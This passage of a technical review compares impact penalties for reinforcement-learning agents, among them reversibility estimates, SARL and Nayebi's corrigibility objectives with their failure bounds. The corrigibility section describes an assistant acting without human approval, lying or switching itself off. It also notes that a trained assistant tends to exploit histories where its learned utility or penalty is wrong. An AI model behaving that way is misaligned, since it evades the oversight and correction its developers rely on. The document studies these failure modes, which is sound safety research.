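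The UVFA took 0.2 seconds per episode in the Soko-coin levels, or about five and a half hours for a run of 100,000 episodes. Its main advantage was lower memory use, since the exact version could not handle three boxes. Krakovna and colleagues thought the approach showed some promise for scaling up, but listed larger environments and a more reliable UVFA as future work.

SafeLife would need a different kind of goal. In levels with spawners, the agent has almost no chance of reproducing an exact board, so nearly every goal state would have a value close to zero and the network would have little to learn. A designer could instead give the network the weights of an encoder-based reward as its goal. Training on several weight vectors after every step, as Krakovna and colleagues did with goals, would let all the auxiliary rewards share the same one million steps. But PPO can't reuse data this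 way, so the auxiliary agent would first have to switch to an off-policy algorithm.

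## Penalties built on other learned estimates

An impact penalty can estimate how much an action changes things without using auxiliary Q-values. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces the Q-values with arbitrary real-valued scores. Other researchers have estimated whether an action can be undone, what a harmless agent would do, and how an action changes the agent's beliefs about things it can't see.

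### Learning reversibility from the order of events

In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) trained a network to put events in chronological order. The network receives two observations in random order, taken from the same recorded episode and no more than a fixed number of steps apart, and predicts which came first. The recording's timestamps give the correct order, so training needs neither rewards nor labels.

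*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) is based on the idea that people can tell the order of two events if the change between them is irreversible. Its example is a glass that falls off a table and shatters. The intact glass always comes first, so the probability of that order is 1. A rubber ball bounces back up, so either position can come first and the probability is about 0.5. If the estimated probability is above a chosen threshold, the program treats the action as irreversible.

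Grinsztajn and colleagues used this estimate in two ways. Reversibility-aware exploration (RAE) subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each irreversible action. Reversibility-aware control (RAC) rejects such actions and makes the agent choose again until it picks a reversible one.

In a small field where the shortest route to the goal crosses grass that turns brown when the agent walks on it, a PPO agent spoiled some of the grass, while a PPO agent with RAE kept to the path and spoiled none. In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. With RAC's filter set to a suitable threshold, an agent that chose its actions at random kept the pole up for the maximum of 50,000 steps, while standard agents without the filter typically scored less than 3,000. To work from the first step, though, the filter needs earlier training on data that includes falling poles.

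The hardest test was Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. Only about 1% of actions are irreversible, and some reversible ones are hard to recognize. In Ferret's example, undoing one push against a wall takes 17 actions. An agent with RAE got stuck less often than the same agent without it and solved virtually all the levels. About half of the levels require an irreversible action, so the penalty did not stop the agent from taking one when necessary.

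### What the order of events leaves out

The main weakness is that the network learns what the agent did, and not what it could have done. Suppose an agent always moves from A to B, and in some episodes then goes back to A. Every episode contains one pair with A first, and the episodes with a return also contain one with B first. If the agent returns in a fraction $q$ of episodes, the probability that A comes first is $1/(1+q)$:

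| Share of episodes in which the agent returns | Probability that A comes first |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 0% | 1.00 |

A move that the agent can always reverse but rarely does looks almost as irreversible as breaking a glass. An auxiliary Q-function has a similar problem if it estimates the value of an imperfect policy, but improving the auxiliary policy reduces the error. Here, improving the task policy could increase the error, because an efficient agent seldom retraces its steps.

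RAE's penalty also doesn't depend on the size of the damage. It is the same for trampling one patch of grass as for burning the whole field, whereas AUP's penalty depends on how much the auxiliary values change.

RAC's lack of a no-op comparison would also cause problems in SafeLife. Levels with spawners keep changing no matter what the agent does, so if the network could recognize the order of successive boards, it would score even waiting as irreversible, and RAC might reject every action. Subtracting the no-op's score would remove much of this effect, but Grinsztajn and colleagues did not test their method in SafeLife.

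*When to Ask for Help* (2022), on agents that learn with little human intervention, compares its method with RAE. The method trains a classifier to detect whether the agent's current state is irreversible. This can identify when an agent is stuck, but a side effect penalty has to be calculated before the agent acts.

### Counting returns

*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) lists four weaknesses of the chronological method. The method can overfit to the agent's habits, its fixed time window misses slow reversals, it uses a single threshold for every situation, and it can't undo a bad action. A window of ten steps, for example, would miss the 17-action reversal in Sokoban.

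They replaced the network with a table. For each action $a$ in state $s$, the program checks whether the agent returns to $s$ within $K$ steps. It sets $y$ to 1 if so and to 0 otherwise, then updates the estimated probability of return:

$$\Phi(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\Phi(s,a) + \alpha y$$

The agent's penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $\lambda(1-\Phi(s,a))$. If an action turns out much worse than the agent's Q-function predicted, the program also returns the agent to its previous state.

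The tests used two standard toy problems. In CliffWalking, where the agent walks along the edge of a cliff, the method reduced falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average return by 55%. In Taxi, where the agent picks up and delivers a passenger, the method reduced illegal actions by at least 99.9% and raised the total reward by 65.7%.

These results provide little evidence for the reversibility estimate itself. When Sorstkins and colleagues removed parts of the method, they found that returning to the previous state was the critical component. That is possible in a simulator but not after an irreversible action in the real world, such as a robot breaking a vase.

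The estimate also depends on the agent's behavior. An agent that walks straight to its goal never returns to the squares behind it, so $\Phi$ falls towards zero and every step gets nearly the full penalty. In SafeLife levels with spawners, the exact same board almost never recurs, so nearly every action would look irreversible.

### Imitating a safe agent

In Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL), Miret and colleagues penalized the main agent for choosing differently from a second, safe agent. The main agent minimizes

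$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \beta\,D(\pi_{\text{main}}, \pi_{\text{safe}})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual PPO loss, $D$ is a distance between the two agents' action probabilities, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance matters. The penalty therefore enters the training loss directly, while AUP changes the reward.

One version used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) when they have no action in common. With $\beta = 0.01$, this distance could add at most 0.007 to the loss. Another version used a Wasserstein distance between learned summaries of the two agents' behaviour.

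The safe agent learned from SafeLife's side effect signal, which the game can provide at every step. Miret and colleagues either trained it alongside the main agent or reused one trained earlier on a different task. For example, a safe agent trained on a removal task with still boards guided a main agent building on changing boards. They halved $\beta$ to 0.005 when reusing a safe agent this way.

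They compared SARL with Wainwright and Eckersley's simple penalty, at a weight of 0.3, and reported the results in charts and words:

| Task | SARL compared with the simple penalty |
|---|---|
| Removal, still boards | Similar episode length, slightly better task performance, slightly more side effects |
| Building, still boards | Similar performance and side effects, with slightly shorter episodes for the Jensen–Shannon version |
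| Removal, changing boards | Learned the task, while the agent with the simple penalty did little and caused few side effects |
| Building, changing boards | Shorter episodes and slightly better performance when both agents trained together, similar results with a reused safe agent |

The clearest advantage was on removal with changing boards, where the simple penalty again led to inaction. The reused safe agents are also encouraging, because they suggest that a network that learns to avoid side effects on one task can help with another. But Miret and colleagues evaluated each agent every 100,000 steps on 100 test levels, kept the version with the best episode length, and reported results on those same levels. This selection makes the results look somewhat better than they would on fresh levels. They also found that the results depended strongly on the settings, and chose the ones they judged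 to give the best balance.

SARL's main weakness is that someone must define side effects before the safe agent can learn to avoid them. AUP was meant to remove this requirement. Since SARL accepts any side effect signal, a designer could combine the two methods by using the AUP penalty as that signal.

The distance between action probabilities is also a crude measure of harm. If the safe agent always waits, the Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.69 whether the main agent always takes a harmless step or always destroys a green cell. If the safe agent chose evenly among waiting and the four moves, the distance would be 0.42 for a main agent that always steps north and still 0.69 for one that always destroys. The measure therefore works better if the safe agent explores many harmless actions, but a reward for avoiding side effects doesn't require it to.

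### AUP in the Procgen games

The public port of AUP to Procgen by udeepam keeps the auxiliary Q-values and changes only the games. It includes code but no results. Its example commands use CoinRun, a platform game, and include an ordinary PPO agent for comparison. The penalized agent loads a folder of Q-functions, so the program appears to support several auxiliary rewards.

Procgen scores only how well the agent plays, so a test of AUP would also need a way to measure side effects in each game.

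### Beliefs about hidden states

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extended AUP to agents that can't observe everything. The paper is about corrigibility, which means an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. In the paper's basic setting, an assistant can act immediately, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off.

The assistant has a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. After it acts and the person responds, its belief becomes $b'$. There are $k$ auxiliary rewards $u_i$, each between 0 and 1. If $\bar{u}_i(b)$ is the expected value of $u_i$ under the belief $b$, the penalty is the average change in these expected values:

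$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\,\bar{u}_i(b') - \bar{u}_i(b)\,\right|$$

Suppose a robot is about to pull a curtain and thinks there is an 80% chance that a vase is behind it. If the vase is there, pulling the curtain will knock it over and break it. One auxiliary reward is 1 if the vase is intact, wherever it is, and 0 otherwise. Pulling the curtain lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.2, a change of 0.8. If the robot thought the chance was only 5%, the change would be 0.05.

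This formula compares expected rewards, whereas the SafeLife penalty compares Q-values. It needs neither an auxiliary agent nor a million steps of training. But it misses damage that appears later, such as a disturbance that takes ten steps to spread across the board.

Nayebi also uses a different baseline, defining the no-op as leaving the world exactly as it is, so the penalty compares the new belief with the current one. Like the simple L1 penalty, it would penalize changes that would have happened anyway in a level with spawners.

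The formula can also miss a change completely, because it averages over the possible states before taking the absolute value. Suppose an assistant considers an alarm equally likely to be on or off. Pressing the toggle changes the alarm in either case, but the expected reward for having it on stays at 0.5, so the penalty is zero.

The opposite error is also possible, because the new belief includes what the assistant learns from the person's response. If the response reveals that the vase was already broken, the expected reward falls and the assistant is penalized for damage it did not cause.

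### Five objectives ranked by weight

Nayebi's assistant maximizes a weighted sum of five separate objectives. In the following example, the weights are made up, the task reward lies between −1 and 1, and the AUP penalty is always either 0 or 1:

| Objective | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 8 |
| Access to the off-switch | Minus the change in the expected availability of the switch | 5 |
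| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 3.5 |
| Low impact | Minus the belief-based AUP penalty | 3 |
| Task | The ordinary task reward | 1 |

The weights have to be far enough apart that the lower objectives can't outweigh the higher ones. If the assistant waits instead of acting without approval, it gains 2 × 8 = 16 from deference. At worst, it loses 7 from truthfulness, 3 from low impact and 2 from the task. Waiting is therefore better by at least 4, which is the first safety margin, $\Delta_1$.

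Replacing a lie with the truth gains 7 and loses at most 5, so $\Delta_2 = 2$. Avoiding the AUP penalty gains 3 and loses at most 2, so $\Delta_3 = 1$.

### The single-step bound

A trained assistant will not maximize this sum perfectly. Nayebi describes its shortcomings with two numbers. The control error, $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$, is the most by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible. The model error, $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$, is the largest difference between the learned utility and the correct one. The assistant fails if it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes any AUP penalty. For a single step, the theorem states that

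$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}), \qquad C = \frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}$$

With margins of 4, 2 and 1, $C = 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.75$. If both errors are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 1.75 × 0.05 = 8.75%.

The proof uses the utility lost in each kind of failure to limit how often that failure can happen. If acting without approval always reduces utility by at least 4 units, an assistant that is 0.01 short of the optimum can do so at most 0.25% of the time. Adding the limits for the three kinds of failure gives $C$.

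This argument doesn't need the model error. Nayebi defines the control error in terms of the correct utility, so it already includes any harm from a bad model, and the limit in the example falls to 1.75%. But developers can't measure the correct utility. If they measured the control error on the learned utility instead, the same steps would give a limit of $C(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$, or 5.25%.

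The required accuracy is high. The weights in the example add up to 20.5, so a total error of 0.01 allows each objective an error of only about 0.0005. If every objective were off by 0.01 in the same direction, the model error would be 0.205 and Nayebi's bound would be 145%, which guarantees nothing.

The third margin is especially fragile when a network estimates the penalty. The margin equals 1 only because the example allows no penalties between 0 and 1. If the smallest possible penalty were 0.1, avoiding it would gain only 0.3 and might lose 2. The low-impact weight would then have to exceed 20, and the higher weights would have to rise with it. A noisy estimate can produce false penalties of almost any size, so no finite weight is certain to be large enough.

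### Errors over every history

The theorem assumes that the model error stays below its limit for every possible history, including those that never appeared in training, and testing can't establish this. Suppose the learned utility is perfect except on one history in 10,000, where it is wrong by 1. The mean squared error is only 0.0001, but the largest error is 1, which raises the bound to 702%.

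The multi-step theorem, like the single-step version, assumes a limit on the largest error over all histories, not on the mean squared error. According to the abstract and introduction, the multi-step result holds if each objective is learned to a given mean squared error, but a small average error does not imply the limit that the theorem assumes.

A weaker assumption would be enough for one step, because the proof compares only the expected utility of the assistant's policy with that of a corrected copy, which waits or tells the truth where the original did not. If the root mean squared error were at most 0.01 on the histories of both policies, the 5.25% limit would still hold. The right data would be hard to get, because an assistant trained to maximize the learned utility will tend to reach histories where that utility is too high, much as a penalized SafeLife agent may find actions with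 underestimated penalties.

### More than one step

Over several steps, correcting one action can change every later reward. The multi-step theorem therefore requires each margin to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the utility in one step. With the example weights, $B_{\max}$ is 20.5. At SafeLife's discount factor of 0.97, every margin would have to exceed about 1,326, but the margins are 4, 2 and 1.

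Larger weights don't solve this, because they also increase $B_{\max}$. Nayebi calculates that suitable weights exist for discount factors below one third when the AUP penalty is all-or-nothing. But raising the low-impact weight forces the three weights above it to rise too. The four weights add up to more than 4.5 times the low-impact weight, while the third margin is always smaller than that weight. The conditions can therefore hold only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 0.1.

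For larger discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, which caps extreme values. Using the same cap at every step would not help once $\gamma$ reaches 0.5, because it would also shrink the margins.

The bound also grows quickly with the number of steps $T$, because it contains the factor $1 + 1/\gamma + \dots + 1/\gamma^{T-1}$. When $\gamma$ is below 0.1, this factor is more than 11,111 after only five steps. The bound is therefore informative only if the errors are small enough to offset this factor.

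### Whether anyone trained the objectives

The paper contains no experiments, but Nayebi proposes ways to build the five objectives for language models. For example, deference could use the probability the model assigns to stopping, and truthfulness could use a factual accuracy test with access to reference documents. For low impact, he proposes measuring distances between the model's internal representations, which would take a single pass through the network.

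He writes that such distances work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but reports no test of this. He adds that longer tasks would need richer training data. A distance between representations also differs from the belief-based penalty in the theorem, so even a successful test would not show that the theorem's assumptions hold.
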